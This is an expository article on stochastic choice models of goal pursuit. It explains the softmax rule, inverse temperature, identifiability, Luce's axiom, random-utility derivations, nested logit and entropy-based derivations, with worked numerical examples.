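# Modelling Goal Pursuit as Stochastic Choice: Goal Values, Temperature and Identifiability

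## Choosing among goals: the basic model

Stochastic choice models of goal pursuit describe mathematically how an agent, which may be a person, an animal or a computer program, chooses one goal from several. In the most common family of models, each goal has a hidden number, its goal value, which represents how much the agent favours it. The agent chooses at random but is more likely to choose goals with higher values. Researchers in psychology, economics and artificial intelligence use these models to predict behaviour and to infer an agent's goal values from its behaviour. Inferring the values is harder than predicting behaviour because quite different values can produce exactly the same behaviour.

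In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) adopt a definition of a goal as a representation of a future state that an agent is motivated to bring about. One of their examples is becoming a doctor. They propose treating the choice of a goal like any other value-based choice. That leaves open how goals get their values and what rule turns those values into a choice. The models discussed here mostly concern the rule.

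### Choosing a goal and choosing an action

Someone who has decided to become a doctor still has to decide what to study tonight. A model can put randomness into the choice of goal, the choice of action, or both. Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, calls selecting a goal and achieving it "related but distinct problems" and gives each its own component. (RL is reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward.) A goal selector picks a goal. An action policy then picks actions in pursuit of it and decides at every step whether to declare the goal finished. The goal stays fixed until the policy declares it finished, and then the selector runs again.

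An agent can use one quantity to choose a goal and another to choose how to pursue it. In *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025), an agent pursuing a goal tries to maximise its expected future reward, where reward means reaching the goal state. If it chose goals the same way, it would repeatedly pick the nearest achievable one. Gershman therefore scores goals by expected prediction error, roughly how much better the pursuit will go than the agent currently estimates. This score falls to zero once the agent knows exactly what to expect from a goal, so the agent moves on to another.

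A model by Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, shows why the choice of a goal should be modelled separately from the choice of actions. Each simulated agent on a grid first draws a target object from its own preference probabilities, then moves towards it with a separately set efficiency, which ranges from random wandering to taking the shortest path. An agent that always wants the blue object but wanders on the way looks erratic, and so does one that walks straight to a different object each time. A model with a single setting for randomness cannot distinguish them, because the randomness is in the first agent's actions but in the second agent's goals.

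As Molinaro and Collins point out, goal selection usually happens inside the agent, and a researcher sees only the actions that follow. But the basic model is easiest to understand if we suppose for now that an observer can record which goal the agent picks each time.

### The softmax rule

Write u(g) for the value of goal g. The softmax rule, also known as the logit or Boltzmann rule, gives the probability of choosing g as

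p(g) = exp(βu(g)) / Σ exp(βu(h)),

where exp(x) means e raised to the power x and the sum runs over every goal h open to the agent. The exponential makes each term positive even when a value is negative, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β is the inverse temperature. It sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. Theorists have derived the rule from choice axioms and from random noise, and experimenters have tried to establish what β measures in real agents, but the arithmetic is the same whatever the answer.

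Suppose an agent has three goals, A, B and C, with values 2, 1 and 0, and that β = 1. The exponentials of these values are about 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and they sum to 11.107. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the agent picks its highest-valued goal about two times in three. Changing β while keeping the values fixed changes these probabilities as follows.

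| β | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.020 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.441 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.001 | 0.041 |

At β = 0, values have no influence on the choice. In the limit of infinite β, the agent always takes the best goal, as Murphy's ideal goal selector does. The last column gives the entropy of each distribution, −Σ p(g) log p(g), where log is the natural logarithm. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. For three goals it is highest, at log 3, when all are equally likely, and it approaches zero as one goal takes all the probability.

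The rule becomes more transparent in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities:

log[p(g)/p(h)] = β(u(g) − u(h)).

Franke and Degen, in their tutorial *The softmax function*, treat this as the most useful fact about the rule because it turns a difference in value directly into a ratio of probabilities. In the example, the log-odds of A over B are 1, so the agent picks A about 2.7 times as often as B. The log-odds of A over C are 2, a ratio of about 7.4. One can thus read β as the log-odds produced by a one-unit difference in value. The formula can also be used to infer value differences from choice frequencies. Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, imagine a woman who goes to the first of two bars on 55% of her evenings out. With β = 1, that implies a value difference of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

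The log-odds formula depends only on the two goals being compared. So if A becomes unavailable, the agent chooses B and C in the same ratio as before, now with probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build the same behaviour into their agents, which drop any object they cannot reach and rescale the remaining probabilities.

Some agents also lean towards a goal for reasons that have nothing to do with its value, habit being the obvious one. A baseline distribution, p0(g), holds the probabilities with which the agent would choose if values played no part. The rule then becomes

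p(g) ∝ p0(g) exp(βu(g)),

where ∝ means "proportional to", so that one still has to divide by the sum. The plain softmax is the special case in which the baseline is the same for every goal. If the agent in the example had a baseline of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, its choice probabilities would be about 0.564, 0.207 and 0.229, and it would choose C more often than B despite C's lower value. Many authors call p0 the agent's prior. That invites confusion with the observer's prior, which is what the person fitting the model believes before seeing any data. The model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contains an example of the latter: a distribution over what an agent's preference probabilities might be, which narrows as the observer watches more trials.

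Notation varies. Franke and Degen write α for the inverse temperature and β for the scale of a noise distribution, which equals 1/α, so their β is the reciprocal of the β defined above. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) also uses α for the inverse temperature, but in *The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2018) α is a learning rate and β has the same meaning as here. Authors who work with the temperature itself often call it τ, as in *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions* (2015), so that β is 1/τ. The letter λ is the most confusing, because it stands for the inverse temperature in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (2017) and for the temperature elsewhere, in which case β is 1/λ.

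### Two changes that make no difference

Adding 100 to every value in the example makes A, B and C worth 102, 101 and 100. With β = 1, this multiplies every exponential in the numerator and denominator by exp(100), so the factor cancels and the probabilities are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The same holds for any constant and any β, because only differences between values enter the log-odds.

Doubling the values to 4, 2 and 0 does change the probabilities if β stays at 1. The agent then chooses A with probability 0.867, as it would if β had doubled instead. But if β is halved to 0.5 at the same time, the exponents βu(g) are again 2, 1 and 0, and the original probabilities return. Franke and Degen prove both results in general. They conclude that a model which leaves all the values and β free has more parameters than choices can determine, unless the modeller adds a further constraint. *Thermodynamics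 as a theory of decision-making* contains a theorem about the same trade-off, which states that if the inverse temperature changes while the choice probabilities and the baseline stay fixed, the values must change to compensate.

With β fixed, the choice probabilities determine the goal values up to an added constant. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proves that two sets of scores with the same softmax probabilities can differ only by a constant. It also shows how to recover the scores, up to that constant, by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average of the logarithms. In the example, this gives 1, 0 and −1, which are the original values shifted down by one.

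Not every random choice rule shares these properties of the softmax. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that samples subgoals in direct proportion to their value. Under that rule, values of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Doubling the values leaves the probabilities unchanged, even without a β to adjust, but adding 1 to each value changes them to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. An observer can therefore learn different things about an agent's values depending on which rule the observer assumes.

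### Identification

Econometricians have studied this kind of problem for about a century under the name of identification. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines a parameter as identified if, given the model, unlimited data of the kind at hand would uniquely determine it. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *identification*, call two versions of a model observationally equivalent when they imply the same distribution of data. If the only data are choices among A, B and C, an agent with values 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1 is observationally equivalent to one with values 4, 2 and 0 and β = 0.5, however many choices are observed.

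Dufour and Hsiao count a function of the parameters as identified if it takes the same value in all observationally equivalent versions. The product β(u(A) − u(B)) equals 1 for both agents, so the softmax model identifies it, even though it identifies neither β nor the values separately. Both agents also rank the goals in the same order, and for each of them u(A) − u(B) equals u(B) − u(C).

Lewbel's definition includes the words "given the model", so what can be identified depends on the model's assumptions. If the model allows an unknown baseline distribution, an agent that values all three goals equally but has a baseline of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 would produce the same record of choices, and the record would no longer identify even the ranking of the goals' values.

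A lack of identification and a lack of data both leave the researcher unsure of the answer, so they are easily confused. The literature on fitting models to biological systems distinguishes them as problems of structural and practical identifiability. In *Think before you fit*, Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) call parameters structurally identifiable if they could be determined from infinite, noise-free data, and practically identifiable if they can be estimated precisely enough from finite, noisy data. Their simplest example of a structural failure is the formula θ₁ exp(θ₂x + θ₃), where changing θ₁ can produce the same effect as changing θ₃. A constant added to every goal value is redundant for much the same reason, since inside an exponential it amounts to a multiplier. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) notes that, under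 a fixed measurement scheme, more data cannot resolve a structural failure.

The three-goal agent illustrates both problems. The true log-odds of A over C are 2, and the estimate has a standard error of about 0.36 after 100 observed choices and about 0.036 after 10,000. More data reduces this error, but it cannot distinguish the version with β = 1 from the version with β = 0.5, because the two fit the choices equally well at both sample sizes.

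Conversely, a parameter can be identified but hard to estimate. *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models* begins with an agent whose values the researcher knows, so β is the only unknown and can be estimated from choices. Even so, *The Importance of Constraint Smoothness* reports from experience that increases in β above 10 have little visible effect on behaviour. The threshold depends on the units of value, but in general, once β is high enough that the agent nearly always chooses its best goal, raising it further changes few choices. With values of 2, 1 and 0, an agent with β = 5 fails to choose its best goal about 7 times in 1,000, and an agent with β = 10 about once in 22,000, so telling them apart takes many observations.

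### Models for prediction and models for explanation

How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Franke and Degen distinguish input-output models, which only have to predict well, from internally meaningful models, whose inner quantities are supposed to correspond to something in the agent, such as the utility it expects from each option. In an input-output model, the modeller can set β to 1 by convention and fit the values on that scale without losing accuracy. But a researcher who wants to report that one person cares more about a goal than another does, or chooses more erratically, cannot rely on this convention, because it assumes that both people are equally erratic and attributes any difference between them to their values.

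Preston and colleagues warn that parameters that are unidentified and unimportant where a model was fitted can become critical to its predictions elsewhere. Suppose a researcher offers the agent a payment for pursuing C, and knows from another source that the payment adds exactly one unit to C's value. For the agent with β = 1, the values become 2, 1 and 1, and the probability of choosing C rises from 0.090 to 0.21. For the agent with β = 0.5, they become 4, 2 and 1, and the probability rises only to 0.14. The two models gave the same probabilities before the payment but give different ones after it, so choices made with the payment can distinguish models that the earlier choices could not.

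Some researchers try to recover only an agent's ranking of its options. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to infer from an agent's choices any function that gives the same ranking, even if the agent used a different function. This requires less than recovering differences in value, and is sensible when only the ranking will be used.

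Tolpin and Dobkin go further and doubt that there need be any hidden values to recover. They argue that a man who eats scrambled eggs on 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest likes the mixture and would be less happy with eggs every day, so he is not failing to choose his favourite. They would state his preference as a probability and derive rewards from it. On that view the question of how to separate β from u does not arise, since the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 fully describe the agent's preferences. To forecast the effect of the payment for C, however, Tolpin and Dobkin would need a further probability expressing how much the agent wants the money, whereas a model with real values and a known β needs only the size of the payment.

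## Deriving the softmax from choice axioms and random noise

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom relating an agent's choices from a small set of options to its choices from a larger one. The softmax rule follows from this axiom in two steps, without assuming hidden values. An older line of work assumes that the agent has a hidden value for each option, adds random noise to each value, and picks the option with the largest total. For one kind of noise, this also gives the softmax.

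### Luce's choice axiom

Let G be the set of all goals open to an agent and S a smaller set drawn from it. Write p(g | S) for the probability of choosing g when only the goals in S are available. Luce's axiom requires that, for every g in S,

p(g | G) = p(S | G) × p(g | S),

where p(S | G) is the probability that a choice from the full set lands somewhere in S. The three-goal agent from the previous section picks B or C on 33.5% of occasions when A is also available, and picks B on 73.1% of occasions when A is not. The axiom then requires it to pick B from all three on 73.1% of 33.5% of occasions, which is 24.5%, as it does.

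To get from the axiom to the softmax, suppose that every goal has some chance of selection from the full set, and let its weight v(g) be that chance, p(g | G). Rearranging the axiom gives

p(g | S) = v(g) / Σ v(h),

with the sum running over the goals in S. A single set of positive weights therefore governs the choices from every subset. Every positive number has a logarithm, so we can pick any positive β and define u(g) as log v(g)/β. Each weight is then exp(βu(g)), and the formula is the softmax. Because this last step works for any β, the axiom carries no information about β.

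The assumption that every goal has some chance of being chosen restricts which agents the model can describe. A real agent might ignore a goal only when a much better one is available, but a goal with a weight of zero would never be chosen over any other.

De Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, state the axiom in an equivalent form: the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are present. This property, known as independence from irrelevant alternatives, is why the agent chose B and C in the same ratio after A became unavailable.

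To test the property, a researcher needs choices from more than one set of goals, because any positive probabilities observed in a single set satisfy the formula when used as the weights. Luce's original characterisation requires data from every possible set, and a later one by Luce and Patrick Suppes applies only when the researcher offers every pair of goals. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus* points out that most experiments and surveys cannot collect either kind of data.

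### Thurstone and random utility

L. L. Thurstone published his theory of comparative judgment in 1927. In modern notation, each option g has a fixed value u(g) plus a random term X(g), and the person picks the option with the largest sum. Economists call this a random utility model. Thurstone tentatively gave the noise a normal distribution. In a passage quoted in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977), he suggested trying other distributions and thought that finding the right one might be the most fundamental discovery yet made in psychological measurement.

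*Probabilising the consumer* dates the idea of random choice in consumer theory to the 1930s, with substantial work in the 1950s. The version that became standard came from Daniel McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, which circulated as a working paper in 1972 and was published in 1974. It connected random utility to a formula that researchers could fit to survey data. In a later survey, *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), McFadden remarked that people could also use, or misuse, the formula without a theory of choice behind it.

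De Palma and Kilani note that mathematical psychologists often take the noise to be variation within one person, whose ranking of the options changes from one occasion to the next. Econometricians more often take it to be variation between people drawn at random from a population, each with a fixed ranking. Under the econometricians' interpretation, a low β can reflect differences in what people want, even if no one chooses erratically.

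### From Gumbel noise to the softmax

Suppose the noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with location 0 and scale 1/β, so that the probability of a draw no larger than x is exp(−exp(−βx)). This distribution, also called the double exponential, has a longer tail on the positive side than on the negative side. Its standard deviation is about 1.28/β, which for β = 1 is larger than the one-unit gap between goals A and B.

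Yellott credits Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley with showing that this noise gives Luce's formula. The short proof he presents turns the comparison into a race:

1. Let Y(g) be a random waiting time with P(Y > y) = exp(−y). Then −log Y(g)/β has exactly the Gumbel distribution above, so we can use it as the noise term X(g).
2. The agent picks the goal with the largest u(g) + X(g). Multiplying by β and exponentiating preserves the order, so this is the goal with the largest v(g)/Y(g), where v(g) = exp(βu(g)). It is also the goal with the smallest Y(g)/v(g).
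3. Call Y(g)/v(g) the goal's finishing time. The probability that g has not finished by time t is exp(−v(g)t), so goals with larger weights tend to finish sooner.
4. Goal g wins at time t if it finishes then and no other goal has finished. The probability density of that event is v(g) exp(−v(g)t) multiplied by exp(−v(h)t) for every other goal h, which simplifies to v(g) exp(−Vt), where V is the sum of all the weights.
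5. Integrating over t from zero to infinity gives v(g)/V, which is the softmax.

In this derivation, β is the reciprocal of the noise scale, so doubling β halves the noise. β has no such interpretation under Luce's axiom alone. β and the values still trade off, because doubling β and halving every value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

Franke and Degen reach the same result by a longer integral. They warn that justifying the softmax by noise means assuming a specific shape for that noise, and that a modeller who knows something about the real source of error would do better to model it directly. Deriving the softmax from entropy avoids assuming any particular noise.

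### Other kinds of noise

Thurstone's normal noise gives the probit model. With two goals and independent noise of standard deviation σ on each value, the probability of choosing A over B is Φ((u(A) − u(B))/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With three or more goals there is no comparably simple formula, and the probabilities usually require numerical integration.

The two models are very hard to tell apart using choices between pairs. Suppose an agent picks A over B 73.1% of the time and B over C equally often. The softmax multiplies the odds and predicts that the agent picks A over C 88.1% of the time, while normal noise implies 89.1%. Even if a researcher knew the first two probabilities exactly, detecting this difference at two standard errors would take about 4,000 choices between A and C. Luce's 1959 book included a table showing how closely the two models agree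 on pairs. Yellott reports that a large set of paired choices that Richard Dawkins published in 1969 fitted both models very well, and fitted Dawkins's own model too, although that one implies 85.5% in this example.

The differences are easier to see in larger sets of goals. The table compares three kinds of independent noise, all with the same variance, applied to goals worth 2, 1 and 0.

| Noise | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | Odds of B over C, A available | Odds of B over C, A unavailable |
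|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (softmax, β = 1) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Normal | 0.657 | 0.261 | 0.082 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Reversed Gumbel | 0.702 | 0.245 | 0.053 | 4.6 | 2.7 |

The odds of B over C stay constant only in the Gumbel row. Independence from irrelevant alternatives therefore fails for normal noise, even when the noise terms are independent and no two goals are alike.

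### Yellott's theorem

Choices between two goals cannot determine the shape of the noise, as the reversed Gumbel distribution in the table shows. This is the Gumbel with its sign flipped, so its long tail is on the negative side. The noise affects a two-way choice only through the difference between its two terms. Flipping both signs turns X(A) − X(B) into X(B) − X(A), which has the same distribution when the terms are independent and identically distributed. An agent with reversed Gumbel noise therefore makes every two-way choice with the same probabilities as a softmax agent. With three goals available, it picks C about 5% of the time, while the softmax agent picks it 9% of the time.

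Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick showed in 1957 that a model of this kind matches Luce's axiom on pairs exactly when the noise differences have a logistic distribution. Yellott uses a construction by R. G. Laha to show that distributions other than the Gumbel and its mirror image also have logistic differences, so matching the axiom on pairs does not uniquely determine the noise distribution. He doesn't expect anyone to base a theory of choice on Laha's example, whose formula fills a page.

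His theorem covers experiments that offer a set of three or more options and every subset of it. Suppose that the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, and that the difference between two of them has a continuous distribution function that is strictly increasing over the whole number line. Then the model is equivalent to Luce's axiom, meaning that the two allow exactly the same collections of choice probabilities as the values vary, if and only if the noise is Gumbel, with any location and any positive scale. One agent's choice frequencies alone may still not reveal whether the noise is Gumbel, because an agent that values all its goals equally chooses each with equal probability under any such noise.

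Earlier proofs by Yellott and by McFadden needed extra assumptions about the noise. In 1977 Yellott conjectured that choices among three options would be enough to distinguish any two shapes of noise, not only the Gumbel from the rest. Yellott gave a counterexample in a later note, but it does not affect the result for the Gumbel.

This result requires the noise to be independent across goals. If a passing mood adds the same random amount to every goal's value, all comparisons stay the same, so an observer who allows for such shared shocks cannot recover the noise distribution. De Palma and Kilani describe a family of correlated Gumbel terms that also yields the softmax exactly. Choices that satisfy Luce's axiom are therefore compatible with independent Gumbel noise, several kinds of correlated noise, or no noise mechanism.

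The Gumbel distribution's asymmetry matters when one asks an agent which goal it would give up. If the agent adds noise to the values as before but names the goal with the smallest total, it names C with probability 0.702, whereas a softmax applied to the negated values would give 0.665. De Palma and Kilani prove that if a single random ranking produces both the best and the worst choices, both can obey Luce's axiom only when all options are equally likely. Yellott describes a way to avoid this restriction, in which the agent reverses the values but not the noise. A researcher who asks people both what they would pursue and what they would drop must choose between these assumptions.

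### A goal offered twice

Suppose an agent chooses between writing a book and learning the piano, and picks each half the time. Now suppose the piano goal comes in two versions, one with lessons on Tuesdays and the other with the same lessons on Wednesdays. The agent does not care about the day, so it would split evenly between any two of the three options. All three weights must then be equal, so the softmax gives each option a probability of a third. Offering a choice of lesson day has therefore lowered the chance of writing a book from a half to a third. One would expect that chance to stay near a half, with about a quarter for each piano version.

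Gerard Debreu made this objection in his 1960 review of Luce's book, using the example of a choice between a Debussy quartet and two performances of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) credit him with anticipating the best-known violation of Luce's model, and note that empirical work has since documented systematic violations.

In the random utility derivation, the extra probability comes from giving each piano version its own independent noise, so the piano has two chances of a high draw. The larger of two independent Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw shifted up by (log 2)/β. Offering the piano twice is therefore equivalent to raising its value by that amount, about 0.69 when β = 1. Changing the shape of the noise would not remove the extra probability, because with three equal values and any independent, identically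 distributed noise, each option has probability one third by symmetry.

If every goal had the same number of copies, the shifts would be equal and would cancel. Yellott considers a choice of coffee, tea or milk, and then the same choice with k identical cups or glasses of each. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should not depend on k. He proves that, among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only the Gumbel model satisfies this for every k and every set of values. So the softmax handles duplicates correctly only when every goal has the same number of them.

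A defender of Luce's axiom could reply that the two piano versions are one goal, which the modeller should list once. That works when the versions differ only in the day of the lessons, but some goals overlap only partly, such as learning the piano and learning the organ, or writing a novel and writing a memoir. The modeller then has to decide how finely to divide each ambition, and under the softmax that decision changes the predictions.

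A fixed baseline distribution does not solve the problem either, because the baseline would have to change with the set of goals on offer. Baseline probabilities of 1/2 for the book and 1/4 for each piano version would give the right choice probabilities for the three options. But if the Wednesday lessons are withdrawn, the same baseline would give the book 2/3 and the remaining piano version 1/3, whereas the agent chooses each half the time.

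### Nested logit and correlated noise

The nested logit model puts similar goals into groups, called nests. Here the two piano versions form one nest and the book is alone in another. Each nest N has a similarity parameter κ, greater than 0 and at most 1, and a weight

W(N) = [Σ exp(βu(g)/κ)]^κ,

where the sum runs over the goals in the nest. The agent chooses a nest with probability proportional to its weight, and then a goal within it by a softmax with inverse temperature β/κ. If κ = 1 in every nest, the model reduces to the ordinary softmax. As κ approaches 0, a nest counts for no more than its best member.

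If all three values are zero, the book has a weight of 1 and the piano nest a weight of 2^κ, so the probability of the book is 1/(1 + 2^κ). This is 0.333 at κ = 1, 0.414 at κ = 0.5 and 0.483 at κ = 0.1, and it approaches one half as κ shrinks. A small κ also makes the agent very sensitive to differences within the nest. If Tuesday lessons were slightly better, the agent would nearly always choose them over Wednesday lessons, which seems right for options that are otherwise the same.

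Correlating the noise terms gives a similar repair. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, considered independence from irrelevant alternatives quite unrealistic in many situations and proposed a probit model with correlated normal noise that was feasible to estimate. With goals, the noise might be correlated because a mood that makes Tuesday lessons appealing makes Wednesday lessons appealing too. If the noise terms have equal variance and the book's noise is independent of the others, the probability of choosing the book is a third when the two piano terms are uncorrelated. It rises to about 0.45 at a correlation of 0.9 and a half at a correlation of 1. The correlation must differ between pairs of options to have this effect, since Yellott shows that normal noise with the same correlation between every pair makes the same predictions as independent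 noise.

These repairs add parameters. Nested logit needs one κ for each nest with more than one goal, and the modeller has to choose the nests. There are 5 ways to group three goals and 115,975 ways to group ten. An unrestricted probit model needs no grouping, but once the scale of the noise is fixed, it has n(n − 1)/2 − 1 free variances and correlations for n goals, which is 2 for three goals and 44 for ten.

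Estimating the extra parameters also requires suitable data. Suppose the only data come from the three-way choice, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A nested model with κ near 0 fits, but so does an ordinary softmax in which the book is worth log 2/β more than either piano version. Their predictions differ once the Wednesday lessons are withdrawn: the softmax predicts that the book is chosen two thirds of the time, and the nested model predicts half the time.

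### Errors at a constant rate

In all the models so far, an agent makes a given mistake less often as the value lost by making it increases. Franke and Degen treat this as part of the motivation for the softmax, since a nearly optimal choice is a more likely mistake than a terrible one. Under a simpler rule without this feature, the agent picks its best goal with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among the rest, whatever their values.

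A researcher cannot distinguish this constant-error rule from the softmax using one observed choice frequency for two goals with a fixed gap in value. If the agent picks the worse goal 26.9% of the time, an error rate of ε = 0.269 fits perfectly, and so does a softmax with a one-unit gap and β = 1. To tell the rules apart, the researcher has to change the gap. With β held at 1, a softmax agent picks the worse goal 47.5% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 4.7% of the time when it is 3. The constant-error agent picks the worse goal 26.9% of the time regardless of the gap's size, and its preference switches abruptly if the ranking reverses.

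Adding a third goal allows a test without changing any values. If both agents pick A 66.5% of the time, the softmax agent picks B more often than C (24.5% against 9.0%), while the constant-error agent picks each 16.8% of the time. If A is then removed, the constant-error agent picks B about twice as often as C instead of equally often, so it also violates independence from irrelevant alternatives.

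Real agents may follow a softmax most of the time and occasionally choose at random through inattention. These lapses are easiest to detect when the goals differ greatly in value. At a gap of 6 with β = 1, a pure softmax agent picks the worse of two goals about once in 400 choices, but an agent that also chooses at random a tenth of the time does so about once in 19. A researcher who fits a pure softmax to the second agent will tend to attribute its lapses to a low β, and will then predict too many mistakes when the gap is moderate.

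## Entropy, information costs and baseline distributions

The softmax can also be derived without noise. The agent chooses all its choice probabilities at once, weighing expected value against a penalty for moving away from its baseline distribution. The optimal probabilities follow a softmax in which each option's exponential term is multiplied by its baseline probability. Researchers have used the same mathematics to describe agents that save effort, are short of information or like variety.

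### Deriving the rule from a trade-off

The agent chooses the probabilities p(g) to maximise

Σ p(g)u(g) − (1/β) Σ p(g) log[p(g)/p0(g)].

The first sum is the expected value. The second is the KL divergence of p from p0, which is zero when the agent follows its baseline and positive otherwise. The temperature 1/β is the amount of value subtracted per unit of divergence, so it has the same units as value. If β and all the baseline probabilities are positive, the solution takes five steps.

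1. Suppose the agent moves a little probability from goal h to goal g. Per unit moved, it gains u(g) − u(h) in expected value and pays an extra (1/β)(log[p(g)/p0(g)] − log[p(h)/p0(h)]).
2. At the best probabilities no such move helps, so the gain equals the extra charge for every pair of goals. This means that u(g) − (1/β) log[p(g)/p0(g)] is the same number for every goal. Call it V.
3. Solving for the probability gives p(g) = p0(g) exp(βu(g)) exp(−βV).
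4. The probabilities must add up to one, so exp(βV) = Σ p0(h) exp(βu(h)), and therefore p(g) = p0(g) exp(βu(g)) / Σ p0(h) exp(βu(h)).
5. Multiplying the expression for V in step 2 by p(g) and summing over the goals gives back the original objective. The maximum attained is therefore V = (1/β) log Σ p0(h) exp(βu(h)).

To check that this is a maximum, we can substitute any probabilities q(g) into the objective, which gives V minus (1/β) Σ q(g) log[q(g)/p(g)]. The sum is again a KL divergence, so it is positive unless q and p are the same.

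In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun obtain the same solution and interpret V as a certainty equivalent, the sure payoff the agent values as much as the chance to choose. As β increases from zero, V rises from the average value under the baseline towards the value of the best goal.

If the baseline gives each of n goals a probability of 1/n, the KL divergence equals log n minus the entropy of p. Since log n is constant, it does not affect which probabilities are best. Penalising the agent for departing from a uniform baseline therefore leads to the same choices as rewarding it for entropy. Both are forms of entropy regularisation and give the ordinary softmax.

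### When the best goal is not the most frequent

Suppose the three-goal agent, with values of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, has baseline probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, perhaps because it has pursued C for years. With β = 1, the terms p0(g) exp(βu(g)) are about 0.739, 0.815 and 0.6, which sum to 2.154. The choice probabilities are 0.343 for A, 0.379 for B and 0.279 for C, so the agent picks B most often although A has a higher value.

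With these probabilities, the expected value is 1.064 and the information cost is 0.297, so the net value is about 0.768, the logarithm of 2.154. Staying at the baseline has no information cost, but its expected value is only 0.5. Always choosing A has an expected value of 2 but an information cost of log 10, or about 2.303, so its net value is about −0.303, which is lower than staying at the baseline.

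| β | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | Expected value | Maximum attained, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.362 | 0.439 | 0.760 | 0.624 |
| 1 | 0.343 | 0.379 | 0.279 | 1.064 | 0.768 |
| 2 | 0.660 | 0.268 | 0.072 | 1.587 | 1.057 |
| 5 | 0.980 | 0.020 | below 0.001 | 1.980 | 1.544 |

The agent's most frequent goal is C until β reaches log 2, or 0.69, then B until β reaches log 3, or 1.10, and A after that. In terms of log-odds,

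log[p(g)/p(h)] = log[p0(g)/p0(h)] + β(u(g) − u(h)).

At β = 1, the baseline contributes −1.099 to the log-odds of A against B, and the values contribute 1. An observer who assumed a uniform baseline would conclude that B was worth about 0.1 more than A.

### An observer's least committal guess

The softmax can also be derived from an observer's ignorance, without assuming an information cost for the agent. Franke and Degen imagine three options worth 0, 0.5 and 1 to an agent whose choices are known to have an average value of 0.75. Infinitely many distributions fit. One is 0.15, 0.20 and 0.65, with an entropy of 0.887. The softmax that fits is roughly 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616, with an entropy of 0.901, the highest of any distribution with that average. In this sense, it is the guess that assumes least beyond the options' values and the average value of the choices.

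The reasoning is easiest to accept when two options are equally good. If the values are 0, 1 and 1 and the average is again 0.75, the agent must pick the worthless option a quarter of the time. It could pick the second option the rest of the time and never the third, but the values give no reason to expect this. The softmax gives each of the two a probability of 0.375.

Under this interpretation β, about 1.67 in the first example, is whatever number makes the model's average value match the average the observer knows, rather than a property of the agent. Any baseline would likewise describe the observer's starting point. Franke and Degen acknowledge that the argument depends on accepting entropy as the measure of neutrality and on the average value being meaningful to know. The argument also supports few predictions. If a payment changes the value of one option, the observer has to learn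 the new average before guessing again, because the argument does not imply that β stays the same.

### Paying for precision

In *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, Mattsson and Weibull (2002) model an agent that has to make an effort to bring about the outcome it wants, and the unpleasantness of that effort counts against the outcome's value. They give axioms for a particular effort cost that yields the softmax. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, use the example of packing for a trip. Checking the suitcase again makes forgetting something important less likely, which may be worth the effort before a long journey abroad but not before a night away.

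Ortega and Braun derive the logarithmic form of effort from assumptions about the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities. They assume that the cost depends only on the probability p of the part that remains, that it rises as p falls, and that narrowing in two stages costs the same in total as narrowing in one. Only a cost of −(1/β) log p meets these conditions. Going from eight equally likely goals to one, for example, costs three times as much as going from two to one.

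Ortega and Braun also compare this to physics, where confining a gas molecule to part of a box takes work proportional to the same logarithm. Steverson and colleagues appeal to the related principle that reducing entropy always uses energy. But the physical minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature, far too small to explain why people don't check their suitcases. Ortega and Braun allow for this by letting the cost of information differ between systems, so the physics suggests the form of the cost but doesn't determine its size.

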